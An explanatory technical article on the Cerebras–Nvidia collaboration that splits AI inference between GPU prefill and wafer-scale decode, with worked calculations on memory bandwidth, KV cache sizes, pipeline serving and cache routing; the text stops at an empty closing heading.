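# The Cerebras and Nvidia collaboration on inference for AI agents

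## What Cerebras and Nvidia announced

The American chip companies Cerebras and Nvidia announced their collaboration on 1 December 2026 at GTC Washington, D.C., an Nvidia conference for developers. They agreed to run AI models on a combination of their machines. Nvidia's machines process the text that goes into a model, and Cerebras' machines generate the text that comes out. Both steps are part of inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. In the joint press release on Nvidia's website, the companies describe a multiyear collaboration that includes engineering work on both inference software and rack-scale systems, which are computers that fill a whole equipment cabinet.

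Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which it first sold for computer graphics and which most AI developers now use. Cerebras is a far smaller company that started in 2015 and went public in May 2026. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one processor, the Wafer Scale Engine, which is roughly the size of a dinner plate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). Amazon, which has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, says that the AI developers OpenAI, Cognition and Mistral use Cerebras machines and that coding agents are a typical use.

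Until this deal, the two companies mostly competed. Peddie (2026) writes in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* that they "once pitched rival answers to AI computing". Their first joint system combines Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs connected by fast links, with the Cerebras CS-3, a system built around a single Wafer Scale Engine.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model answers a request in two quite different stages, and the design depends on this. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) uses the example of someone who gives a model a long incident report and asks for three findings. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Suppose, for illustration, that the report and question total 10,000 tokens and the answer is 300.

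The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt. All 10,000 tokens are available from the start, so the machine can work on many of them at once. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. Engineers call the user's wait for that token the time to first token.

The next stage is decode, in which the model generates the rest of its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the text before it. After the first token, the 300-token answer takes another 299 rounds. Each round is a small step that must wait for the previous one, whereas a machine can do the large amount of work in prefill in parallel.

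The key-value (KV) cache connects the stages. Most current language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when processing a later one. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The model compares a later token with the keys to work out how much weight each earlier token should get, then combines the values according to those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the machine can store them in the KV cache and reuse them.

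Without the cache, the machine would have to process the entire text again for each new token. It would process 10,000 tokens to produce the first token of the answer, 10,001 to produce the second, and so on, for a total of about 3 million. With the cache, it processes each token once, about 10,300 in all. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of N tokens, the totals are NP + N(N − 1)/2 without a cache and P + N − 1 with one. However, the cache uses more memory as the text gets longer, and the machine has to read from it at every step of decode.

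Inference is called aggregated when prefill and decode run on the same machines, and disaggregated when they run on separate pools of machines, which may use identical GPUs. Cerebras uses "disaggregated" more narrowly. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) defines it as GPUs handling prefill and Cerebras systems handling decode. That post dates from 17 November, two weeks before the Nvidia announcement, and the system it describes was already in production with GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in that market. The 1 December announcement therefore added a new GPU supplier to an existing design.

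In the Nvidia version, the incident report goes to a GB300 NVL72 rack, which processes it and builds the KV cache. The cache must then reach a CS-3 before the system can generate the rest of the answer. Nvidia's open-source Dynamo software assigns requests to machines, and Cerebras' KVPortal software moves the cache across the network. GeekRadar points out that a long prompt means more work for the rack and usually a larger cache to send, so a congested network can cancel some of the time saved by the faster hardware.

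An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results between steps, so it repeats this cycle many times. NodoZone's *NVIDIA y Cerebras unen sus sistemas para la inferencia de IA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a software project and then checks a correction. The output of decode may be an instruction to a tool, such as a command to run tests, rather than an answer for a person. The tool's result goes back to the model as new input, which needs prefill before the next round of decode. The waits add up, so a delay that a person would hardly notice in a single chat reply can matter in a task with fifty steps.

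### The design and the companies' case for it

The companies announced a reference design, a blueprint for data center operators to install Nvidia GPUs and Cerebras systems in one cluster. It specifies a network fast enough to carry KV caches from the GPUs to the Cerebras systems. It also lets operators move GPUs between prompt processing for the joint system and other workloads as demand changes. The companies promise this flexibility only for the GPUs, which makes sense because GPU racks are more general-purpose than Cerebras systems and can easily be used for other work when there are few prompts to process.

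Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two*, notes that a reference design is neither a merger nor a supply contract. It lets customers buy the combination but does not oblige anyone to do so. It also does not indicate how many racks either company expects to sell, so the size of the collaboration is hard to judge from the design alone.

Sean Lie, the cofounder and chief technology officer of Cerebras, gave the technical argument in the release. He said the demands on inference shift with each generation of models: reasoning models produce longer output, while agents "carry more context from one step to the next". A reasoning model writes out long intermediate work before it answers, which lengthens decode. An agent's growing history of files, tool results and earlier attempts lengthens the prompt at each step, which makes the cache larger and also adds to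 prefill unless the system can reuse the cache from the step before. If the two loads grow at different rates, an operator has a reason to want separate pools that can grow separately. Lie's argument supports splitting the stages, but it doesn't by itself establish that the second pool should consist of wafers.

Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, said that agents are creating a need for faster inference and for new kinds of it, and that the combination offers "long-context, extremely low-latency inference". Long context means that the model can take in a great deal of text at once, and low latency means that the user waits only briefly. It is hard to achieve both because longer prompts take longer to process. Buck gave no figure for either, so the phrase is best read as a description of the engineers' goal.

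The companies place the product in the "premium range" of the inference market, which presumably means customers who will pay more for faster answers. The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) lists the intended applications as coding agents, scientific research and drug discovery, financial research, and tools for shopping and retail decisions. In most of these, an agent takes many steps while a person or another program waits for the result.

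The release describes two benefits. Agents should respond sooner and finish multistep tasks faster for each user. The system should also deliver greater throughput per megawatt, meaning more tokens served per second for each megawatt of power the machines draw, which matters to an operator whose site has a fixed supply of electricity. GeekRadar points out that a slow handover could reduce the speed gain for each user even while the site served more users overall, so the two benefits need separate measurements.

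The companies also don't name a baseline for their second claim, "greater throughput per megawatt." It could be Cerebras machines alone, Nvidia machines alone, or both. Cerebras compared its earlier pairing with AMD to Cerebras machines alone. If the new claim uses the same baseline, it doesn't show whether a data center that already runs on Nvidia GPUs would serve more tokens per megawatt by adding wafers.

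### What has begun and what is still a plan

The announcement mixes work in progress with intentions of varying firmness.

| Status on 1 December 2026 | Part of the announcement |
|---|---|
| Begun | Deployments in customers' own data centers |
| Promised for 2026 | Availability through Cerebras Cloud, the company's online inference service |
| Planned for 2027 | Extension to Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and Cerebras' CS-4 and CS-5 systems |
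| Under exploration | Nvidia's NVLink Fusion and MGX; attention–FFN disaggregation |

The companies' statement that deployments "have also begun" is the strongest evidence that the system exists outside a laboratory. This evidence is thin, because the companies did not name a site or say how many machines were involved. The statement could describe a cluster that already serves paying users or a first delivery of racks that nobody has switched on yet. Peddie and other writers also reported the deployments, but did not name a customer or location.

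Cerebras Cloud will probably be the first place where outsiders can test the combination, since developers can send requests to it without buying hardware. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that Cerebras is building the reference design into that service and expects to offer it before the end of 2026. The companies gave no exact launch date, and on 2 December 2026 NodoZone described the service as still being planned.

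The plans for 2027 are less firm. According to Voltgrid News, the companies describe them as forward-looking, a label public companies use for statements about the future that may turn out wrong. The roadmap extends the same division of work to newer machines from both companies, so it depends on both product schedules.

The companies are only studying the ideas in the last group. NVLink Fusion would open Nvidia's fast internal connection to processors from other firms, and MGX is Nvidia's open standard for building racks. Both could bring the two kinds of machine physically and electrically closer together than an ordinary data center network does.

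Attention–FFN disaggregation is a more radical change. A typical language model has many layers, each with an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token separately. Faisal explains that this method would separate the two parts. In the present design, a request moves from one kind of machine to the other once, after prefill. If the two parts of each layer ran on different machines, data would have to move back and forth at every layer for every token of the answer. Even small delays would add up quickly, which may be one reason the companies are also looking at tighter connections.

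### What the companies did not disclose

The gaps in the announcement are large enough to limit what anyone can conclude from it. Faisal and Voltgrid News between them identify most of what is missing:

- The financial terms and the volumes. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much equipment the deal will move, or whether money passes between the two companies at all.
- The customers. Nobody outside the companies can ask an operator how the system performs, or check how far the deployments have got.
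- Tokens per second. The companies published no speed for the pairing, either for one user or for a whole cluster, and no other benchmark results.
- Power. The makers' documents give ratings for each kind of rack, but there is no figure for a combined cluster at work.
- The ratio of GPUs to wafers, that is, how much prefill hardware the design needs for each CS-3.

The ratio determines how many racks an operator has to buy from each company and, as Voltgrid News observes, how the split affects a site's total power. There may be no single ratio to publish, because it depends on the workload. An agent that reads a whole code base and returns a one-line correction needs far more prefill per output token than a reasoning model that gets a short question and writes for several minutes. But the companies could have given the ratio for one model and one stated mix of requests, along with the speed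 and power draw, so that outsiders could start checking the claim about throughput per megawatt.

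## Why GPUs process the prompt and wafers generate the output

A processor running a model has to fetch numbers from memory and calculate with them, and the slower of these two tasks limits its speed. Prefill usually keeps the arithmetic units busy and leaves much of the memory bandwidth unused, while decode does the reverse. A machine that suits one stage therefore tends to be an expensive way to do the other.

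### Calculations per byte

Engineers describe this balance with arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a task performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give the formula for multiplying two matrices, which is most of what a language model does. If one matrix has M rows and K columns and the other has K rows and N columns, the job takes 2MNK calculations. It moves (MK + KN + MN)b bytes, where b is the number of bytes per value, so the intensity is:

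2MNK / ((MK + KN + MN)b)

The K × N matrix holds the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and M is the number of tokens the machine processes together. When M is small compared with K and N, the weights account for nearly all the bytes, and the formula simplifies to about 2M/b. With one-byte weights, the machine does 2 calculations per byte when it processes a single token, and up to 2,000 when it processes 1,000 tokens together.

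Each chip has a break-even intensity, which is its peak calculation rate divided by its memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 15,000 trillion calculations per second at 4-bit precision for each GPU in the rack, and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. The GPU therefore needs 1,875 calculations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Below that figure, memory bandwidth limits the speed, and above it, computation does. (The GPU calculates more slowly at 8-bit precision, which lowers the threshold, but it stays far above 2.)

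Newer GPUs are less well matched to decode than older ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts single-token decode at one or two calculations per byte. It also reports that Nvidia's H100 improved on the A100 more in computation than in bandwidth, so the H100 needs more calculations per byte to use its full computing speed.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If one with 70 billion one-byte weights processes the 10,000-token incident report from the earlier example, prefill takes 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 calculations, or 1.4 quadrillion, before counting attention. One GB300 GPU would need at least 93 milliseconds for these calculations, even at its 4-bit peak, but it can read the 70 GB of weights in under 9 milliseconds. Computation therefore limits prefill speed, because it takes about ten times as long as reading the weights.

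In decode, the GPU has to read the same 70 GB for each new token. The read still takes 8.75 milliseconds, while the calculations for one token take about 0.01 milliseconds at peak speed. So one GPU can generate at most about 114 tokens per second for a single user (8,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token), and faster arithmetic units wouldn't raise that limit.

*HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that agree with this, from prefill runs on an A100 with four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (weights). With a 4,000-token prompt, the GPU left about 97 percent of its memory bandwidth idle, and with 16,000 tokens, more than 99 percent. According to the paper, computation becomes the limit at roughly 1,000 tokens.

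The usual pattern, in which compute limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, has exceptions at the extremes. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in simulations that very short prompts, of around 64 tokens, make prefill depend more on memory bandwidth because each weight gets little reuse. Very long prompts can have the same effect because attention's demands grow with the square of the prompt's length. Decode depends more on compute when a machine serves many requests at once. The short-prompt exception could well apply to an agent that sends a few new tokens after each tool call and reuses the cache for everything else.

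### Sharing the read and splitting the model

GPU operators rarely serve one user at a time. They batch requests so that the GPU can read each weight once and apply it to one token from every request. Each request normally has its own KV cache, though, so the GPU has to read the caches separately. One round of decode therefore takes about (W + BC) ÷ memory bandwidth, where W is the size of the weights, B is the number of requests and C is the size of one cache.

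Suppose each cache takes 2 GB, about what Wei and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 8,000 tokens. For the 70 GB model on one GB300 GPU, the formula gives:

| Requests in the batch | Time per round | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 ms | 111 | 111 |
| 32 | 17 ms | 60 | 1,910 |
| 104 | 35 ms | 29 | 2,990 |

A batch of 104 requests fills the 278 GB of memory that SemiAnalysis counts as usable on each GPU. The GPU then produces 27 times as many tokens per second as it would for a single request, but each user waits almost four times as long per token. Without the caches, the GPU could process about 940 requests at once before arithmetic became the limit, but with caches of this size it runs out of memory first.

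An operator can speed up a single user's output by splitting the model over several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and reads only that slice. The 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack can together read 70 GB in 0.12 milliseconds, which would allow about 8,200 tokens per second.

But each GPU then has only part of every result, and the GPUs have to add their parts together before continuing. *SiFAR* (2026), which proposes a faster way to do this, counts two such exchanges in every layer. A model with 80 layers needs 160 of them per token, one after another. If each exchange takes 1 microsecond, the ceiling falls from 8,200 to about 3,550 tokens per second. At 5 microseconds, it falls to about 1,085, and the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for each other.

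Researchers at Nvidia reached a similar threshold. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated that exchanges must take around 1 microsecond for high memory bandwidth to be useful. They thought future hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

Higher-bandwidth links alone won't fix this. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that links between A100 GPUs levelled off at roughly 250 GB/s, against a theoretical peak of about 600 GB/s. The fixed delay of each exchange, or latency, mattered most with small batches, while bandwidth mattered most with large ones. Fast services use small batches, so their problem is latency. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*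 (2026), the designers of supercomputer links put bandwidth well ahead of latency because they were designing for training.

### The machines side by side

A GPU keeps weights and caches in HBM, stacks of memory beside the processor. Cerebras keeps them in SRAM on the wafer, next to the circuits that use them. Each WSE-3 core has 48 KiB of its own memory, according to Lockwood's technical notes on the chip, for a total of 44 GB across 900,000 cores. Because all the cores can read at once, the combined bandwidth is very high.

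The GB300 figures below come from Nvidia and SemiAnalysis, and the Cerebras memory figures come from ServeTheHome and Cerebras. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes, and a PFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations per second.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak dense computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 GPU | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | 15 PFLOPS at 4 bits |
| GB300 NVL72, 72 GPUs | 20 TB HBM | up to 576 TB/s | 1,080 PFLOPS at 4 bits |
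| CS-3, one WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21 PB/s | 15.6 PFLOPS at 16 bits |
| CS-4, three WSE-3 Turbos | 132 GB SRAM | 129.6 PB/s | 75 to 94 PFLOPS at 16 bits |

Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOPS for the WSE-3. This is a "sparse" figure, which applies only when the chip can skip most calculations because they involve zeros. Xie and colleagues divide it by eight to get the dense figure in the table. For the WSE-3 Turbo, The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives 25 dense PFLOPS per wafer, while doubling the SemiAnalysis estimate for the older chip gives 31. The table shows this range for three wafers.

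The computation column shows why an operator would process prompts on GPUs rather than the wafer. A CS-3 has about the same peak as one GB300 GPU, and the rack has 72 of those GPUs. The comparison favors the GPU, because its figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the wafer's 16-bit arithmetic. Xie and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that most production inference is moving to 4 bits. They also consider 16 GPUs, or about a million dollars of hardware, a fair match for one wafer. For that money, an operator would get much more prefill from the GPUs.

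In decode, the WSE-3 has the advantage. At 2 calculations per byte, a GB300 GPU can reach only 16 trillion calculations per second, about a thousandth of its peak. The WSE-3 needs only 0.74 calculations per byte to keep all its arithmetic units busy, so in theory it can do so even with a batch of one.

All this supports using GPUs for prefill, but it doesn't show that they need to be this expensive. HBM accounts for about 45 percent of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's B200, according to Wei and colleagues, and prefill leaves nearly all of the memory's bandwidth unused. They got good results by running prefill on chips with cheaper memory. An operator who buys GB300 racks pays for the extra bandwidth but gets more flexible machines.

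Davies and colleagues object to using wafers for decode too, concluding that designs with DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM, have a fundamental advantage in throughput per dollar and per watt. They work for a company that sells such designs, but their conclusion fits the capacity column, since a machine that holds more caches can serve more users with each read of the weights. So the main argument for wafers is speed for each user.

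### Where the 5,400-fold figure comes from

In its November post on the AMD pairing, Cerebras said its chip has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a typical GB300 GPU. That is correct for the newer wafer, the WSE-3 Turbo. *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras' product page for the CS-4, lists 43.2 PB/s for one WSE-3 Turbo, which is 5,400 times the GPU's 8 TB/s. The WSE-3 in a CS-3 has 21 PB/s, about 2,600 times the GPU's bandwidth.

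The difference matters because the production results in that post came from CS-3 systems, which the first Nvidia design also uses. Cerebras had claimed less for the CS-3 in March, when *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) gave it 1,000 to 2,000 times the "effective" bandwidth of a B200.

Talpade also says the wafer has 350 times the GPU's SRAM capacity. This ratio and the 5,400-fold bandwidth ratio compare the wafer with different kinds of GPU memory. Dividing the wafer's 44 GB by 350 gives about 126 MB, which can only be the SRAM on the GPU itself, while the bandwidth ratio uses the GPU's HBM. The GPU has 6.5 times as much HBM as the wafer has SRAM.

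The ratios also depend on how many GPUs one wafer is compared with. One CS-3 has about 36 times the bandwidth of a complete GB300 rack, and about 160 times that of the 16 GPUs that Xie and colleagues consider comparable in cost. Those 16 GPUs have about 100 times the wafer's memory.

### Why the speed gain is so much smaller

The expected speedup for users is 10 to 40 times, far less than 2,600-fold. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) expect a CS-3 to generate about 2,000 tokens per second for one user on frontier models, and a CS-4 nearly 4,000. They expect about 100 from Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at a reasonable number of users, with a theoretical limit of 200.

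Figures from services in use are similar. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Ultrafast mode runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model roughly 14 times faster on Cerebras chips. This is probably the most useful comparison because it concerns one large model that customers pay for. Cerebras advertises that the CS-4 is up to 30 times faster. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* traces this figure to a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, at more than 4,400 tokens per second per user, and The Next Web notes that Cerebras did not name the GPU systems in the comparison.

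An older case shows the size of the gap more exactly. When Cerebras opened its inference service in 2024, it quoted 450 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B (Willison, 2024, *28th August 2024*). Xie and colleagues report that the company spread Llama 3 70B over four wafers, which suggests two-byte weights, or 140 GB. Dividing one wafer's 21 PB/s by 140 GB gives a ceiling of 150,000 tokens per second, and the service ran at 0.3 percent of that. Its speed was still about eight times the ceiling of 57 tokens per second for one GB300 GPU with the same weights.

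The WSE-3's computing speed explains part of the shortfall. Each one-byte weight requires 2 calculations, but the cores can do only 0.74 for every byte the memory can deliver. Even without delays, the wafer's full 15.6 PFLOPS is only about 980 times what a GB300 GPU can manage at 2 calculations per byte, well below the wafer's 2,600-fold advantage in memory bandwidth.

A token has to pass through a model's layers in sequence, and Cerebras assigns the layers to different regions of the wafers. While the token is in layer 12, the cores that hold layer 13 can't yet do anything for that user. The headline bandwidth counts every core reading at the same moment, which happens only when many requests are at different points in the model, so it is a much better guide to total output than to how long one person waits.

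By a rough estimate, this lowers the ceiling from 150,000 tokens per second to about 6,000. A WSE-3 core needs about 2 microseconds to read all of its own memory. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so if each layer takes one such read, a token needs at least 160 microseconds. The rest of the gap probably comes from moving results between cores, from attention and from software, which Cerebras has had two years to improve since then.

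Delays between wafers add to this. Xie and colleagues put the trip from one CS-3 to another at 5 microseconds. On the CS-4, it takes 3 microseconds through a network switch and 2 over a direct link. A large model needs dozens of these trips for every token.

### Serving a model that needs 59 wafers

The best models are now many times too large to fit on a single wafer. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains Cerebras's solution using Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Chieng rounds the model's size to 3 trillion weights of 4 bits (half a byte) each. These take up 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB per layer if divided evenly over 93 layers.

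The number of layers that fit on a wafer depends on their kind of attention:

- 24 layers use full attention and need a KV cache that grows with every token. Chieng gives each of them its own wafer, where 16 GB of weights leave 28 GB for caches.
- 69 layers use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead. Two of them fit on a wafer, so they need 35 wafers.

The total is 59 wafers, which would mean 59 CS-3 systems or 20 CS-4 systems.

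These are round numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives 2.8 trillion weights, which makes the model smaller than the round numbers imply. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page notes that some weights, including those for attention, are not in the 4-bit format, which makes it larger. Chieng also calls the full-attention layers "dense", which can mislead because Moonshot uses the word for only one of the 93 layers.

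The other 92 layers each contain 896 small networks called experts, and a token uses only 16 of them, plus two that all tokens share. Moonshot counts 104 billion active weights per token, under 4 percent of the total. Decode for one user therefore reads far less than 1.5 TB per token, but the machines still have to store all the weights because the next token may need other experts. Using so few experts per token also makes batching less effective on GPUs. If 64 requests were routed to experts independently and evenly, together they would need about two-thirds of the experts in each layer, so each read of an expert's weights would serve fewer tokens than a read in a dense model.

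#### How a token crosses the wafers

The wafers work as a pipeline. Each wafer runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next, and the last one produces the token. The weights stay in place because moving them would take too long. A CS-3 has only 150 GB/s of bandwidth to the outside, so sending a single 16 GB layer would take a tenth of a second. K3's activations for one token are a list of 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB at two bytes each, which the link can carry in about 0.1 microseconds. K3 also uses results from earlier layers, so the real transfer may be several times larger, but it is still tiny compared with a layer's weights.

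The same slow link rules out tensor parallelism across wafers. Xie and colleagues say that any method with heavy exchanges at every layer is impossible at 150 GB/s, which leaves the pipeline as the only practical option. They trace the low bandwidth to how the wafer is made. The factory prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, so Cerebras can't add network circuits only at the edge. It would have to repeat them in every pattern, and most would end up in the middle, where they have nothing to connect to.

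With only one request in the pipeline, 58 of the 59 wafers would be idle at any moment. Cerebras avoids this by keeping many requests in the pipeline, so while one wafer works on request A, the wafer before it works on request B. Each stage can also process a small group of requests, called a micro-batch. Chieng notes that smaller micro-batches make each request faster, while larger ones raise total throughput. In production, Cerebras divides the model into stages smaller than a layer, so it needs even more requests to fill them.

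A full pipeline keeps the wafers busy, but it doesn't reduce the time each token spends traveling between them. At 2 microseconds per step, 59 steps take 118 microseconds, counting the return to the first wafer. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size, or 500 to 1,000 microseconds per token, so travel would take between an eighth and a quarter of that time. At the CS-3's 5 microseconds per step, travel would take 295 microseconds, which alone would limit the speed to about 3,400 tokens per second.

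This makes one of Cerebras' larger claims look hard to meet. On its CS-4 page, the company promises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models above 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 50 trillion weights need at least 568 wafers. The steps between wafers would take more than 1.1 milliseconds, which allows fewer than 900 tokens per second even if all calculation were instantaneous. Cerebras could still keep the promise if each pass yielded more than one token, as in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

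#### How many requests fit

Each of the 24 full-attention wafers has 28 GB for caches, and every active request takes up some of that space on all 24. Chieng assumes an average request of 256,000 tokens and one byte per stored number. The only other figure needed to calculate how many requests fit at once is the size of the cache for one token in one layer.

K3 compresses its cache. Instead of separate keys and values for each of its 96 attention heads, it stores one shared list from which the heads work out what they need. The settings that SemiAnalysis reproduces give 512 numbers for this list and 64 for a part that normally records position, so a token takes about 576 bytes per layer. The calculation is then short:

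- One request needs 256,000 × 576 bytes, or about 147 MB, on each wafer.
- 28 GB ÷ 147 MB gives 189 requests.

The group of 59 wafers can hold 189 requests at once. That is the total for the group, not the number for each of the 24, because every request occupies all 24. If the model doesn't store the 64 extra numbers, which is possible because K3 switches off the usual position encoding, about 213 requests fit. Both figures are upper limits because the wafers also need room for working data.

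The linear-attention wafers don't lower this limit. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that each head in those layers keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. The matrix stays the same size however long the text grows. Even at four bytes per number, the spare 12 GB on such a wafer would hold the matrices for more than 900 requests.

In the full-attention layers, the cache grows with every token, so doubling the context halves the number of requests:

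| Average request | Cache per wafer | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 37 MB | 759 |
| 128,000 tokens | 74 MB | 379 |
| 256,000 tokens | 147 MB | 189 |
| 1,048,576 tokens (K3's maximum) | 604 MB | 46 |

At K3's maximum context length, there are fewer requests than wafers, so even with one request per wafer, at least 13 wafers would be idle at any moment. Long contexts therefore leave some of the wafers' computing capacity unused as well as filling their memory.

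Compressing the keys and values makes the design workable. If K3 stored a full key and value of 128 numbers each for all 96 heads, one 256,000-token request would take 6.3 GB on each wafer, and only four such requests would fit at once.

Coding agents send long requests. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from tools such as Claude Code and Codex and found a median input of about 96,300 tokens, while Cerebras had planned for an average of 64,000. At 96,300 tokens, K3's limit falls from 759 requests to 504. In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 wafers at a context of a million tokens, and that the caches needed to serve 256 requests at once would raise this to about 40.

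GPU racks hold much more data than wafers but read it more slowly. One GB300 NVL72 rack could hold K3's 1.5 TB of weights and still have room for more than 4,500 requests of 256,000 tokens. With its memory that full, the rack would need about 35 milliseconds to read everything, so each user would get fewer than 30 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis estimated in May that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks. At that ratio, the 59 wafers would cost about as much as 12 racks, so a buyer who chooses the wafers for their speed gives up a lot of memory capacity.

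Cerebras can't easily add SRAM to the wafer. The WSE-3 has 44 GB, only 4 GB more than the WSE-2, and the WSE-3 Turbo is the same chip at double the clock speed, with the same 44 GB. Xie and colleagues point out that SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking in newer manufacturing processes, so more memory would have to take space from the cores. Cerebras is exploring bonding a second wafer, made of memory, to the first. The attention–FFN split that the two companies are studying would also reduce the demand for SRAM, by keeping the growing caches in the GPUs' HBM and using the wafers' SRAM mainly for weights.

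## How a request and its cache move between the machines

The GPUs build the prompt's KV cache and send it over a network to the wafers, which can't start on an answer until they have it. Voltgrid News calls this transfer the hard step for long contexts and notes that any figure for time to first token will depend on it. Nancy Zheng, Cerebras' vice president of engineering for AI inference, gave a talk on this design in November at QCon SF, a software conference. Zheng wrote in the abstract that the connection between the machines quickly becomes the most critical part of the system.

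Take a coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Cerebras used the same model for its production test with AMD GPUs, and OpenAI has published the model's configuration, so anyone can work out how large the cache is. In the Nvidia design, the request takes this path:

1. Dynamo's router picks a GPU worker, preferring one that already holds the cache for the start of the prompt. (A worker is one running copy of the model, on one GPU or several.)
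2. The worker runs prefill on the rest of the prompt.
3. KVPortal, which runs on the GPUs, sends the cache to the CS-3 systems by RDMA over Ethernet.
4. The wafers generate the answer and stream it back.

### Choosing a GPU worker

An agent's tenth request usually begins with the same text as its ninth, including the instructions, the files it has read and the earlier tool results. A worker that still has the cache for this text needs to prefill only the new text. The match must be exact and start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it. If a program puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the system can reuse almost nothing.

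The News International lists cache-aware routing, cache tiering and request scheduling as Dynamo's jobs in the joint design. Nvidia's 2025 documentation for Dynamo explains how the routing works. Workers report which blocks of cache they store and delete, and the router chooses the worker with the lowest cost:

cost = w × (prompt blocks still to prefill) + (blocks already active on the worker)

The operator sets the weight w. Suppose w is 1 and a block holds 100 tokens, so the agent's 100,000-token prompt fills 1,000 blocks. Worker A has 950 of them in its cache, which leaves 50 to process, and it has 300 blocks active for other requests, for a total of 350. Worker B has none of the prompt in its cache and 40 active blocks, for a total of 1,040. The router picks A because its total is lower. If A had 1,000 active blocks, its total would be 1,050 and the router would pick B, even though B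 would have to process the whole prompt again.

Nvidia wrote this rule for clusters in which GPUs also run decode. In the joint design, a GPU worker's load is mostly prompts waiting for prefill. The companies have not said whether they changed the formula to reflect that.

Agents make it harder to choose which worker should handle a request. *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo* (Simpson, 2026) describes sessions that start with a large prefill, call the model repeatedly and run subagents in parallel. If ten subagents share the same long context, sending all their requests to the worker that already has its cache saves prefill but creates a queue. Spreading the requests out avoids the queue, but several workers then have to build or fetch the same cache.

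### Keeping caches for later

An agent can reuse its cache only if the cache is still there when the agent returns. While an agent waits for a test run to finish, its 3.7 GB cache (calculated below) sits unused in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a November post, Nvidia (2026) describes HBM as the fastest, most expensive and most contested kind of memory in a data center, and cites an idle session's cache as an example of what fills it.

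Cache tiering moves idle caches to cheaper memory. Dynamo's documentation describes four levels: GPU memory, the server's main memory, local solid-state drives and shared storage. When the agent sends its next request, the worker loads the cache back instead of recomputing it. Loading a 3.7 GB cache from a drive that reads 10 GB per second would take 0.37 seconds, so the lower levels help only when prefill would take longer than loading.

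The benefit can be large for long prompts. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026) reports 5.8 times the throughput and a drop in time to first token from 60 seconds to 10. Singh writes for Red Hat, which sells the software tested. Alibaba Cloud runs a tiered cache as a commercial service, and *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cache cuts time to first token by up to 80 percent. Each piece of its memory tier is on the same virtual machine as the matching piece of storage, so most movement between tiers stays off the network. This would also help in the joint design, where the network has to carry caches to the wafers as well.

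The scheduler, which decides when each request runs, has to account for both pools. If the GPUs process prompts faster than the wafers can accept the resulting caches, the caches pile up. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, also splits prefill from decode in its AI service. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes Cloudflare's load balancer, which estimates how many tokens are in progress at each prefill and decode server and spreads them evenly. Counting tokens works better than counting requests because one agent's prompt can be a thousand times as long as another user's question.

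### From GPU memory to the wafer

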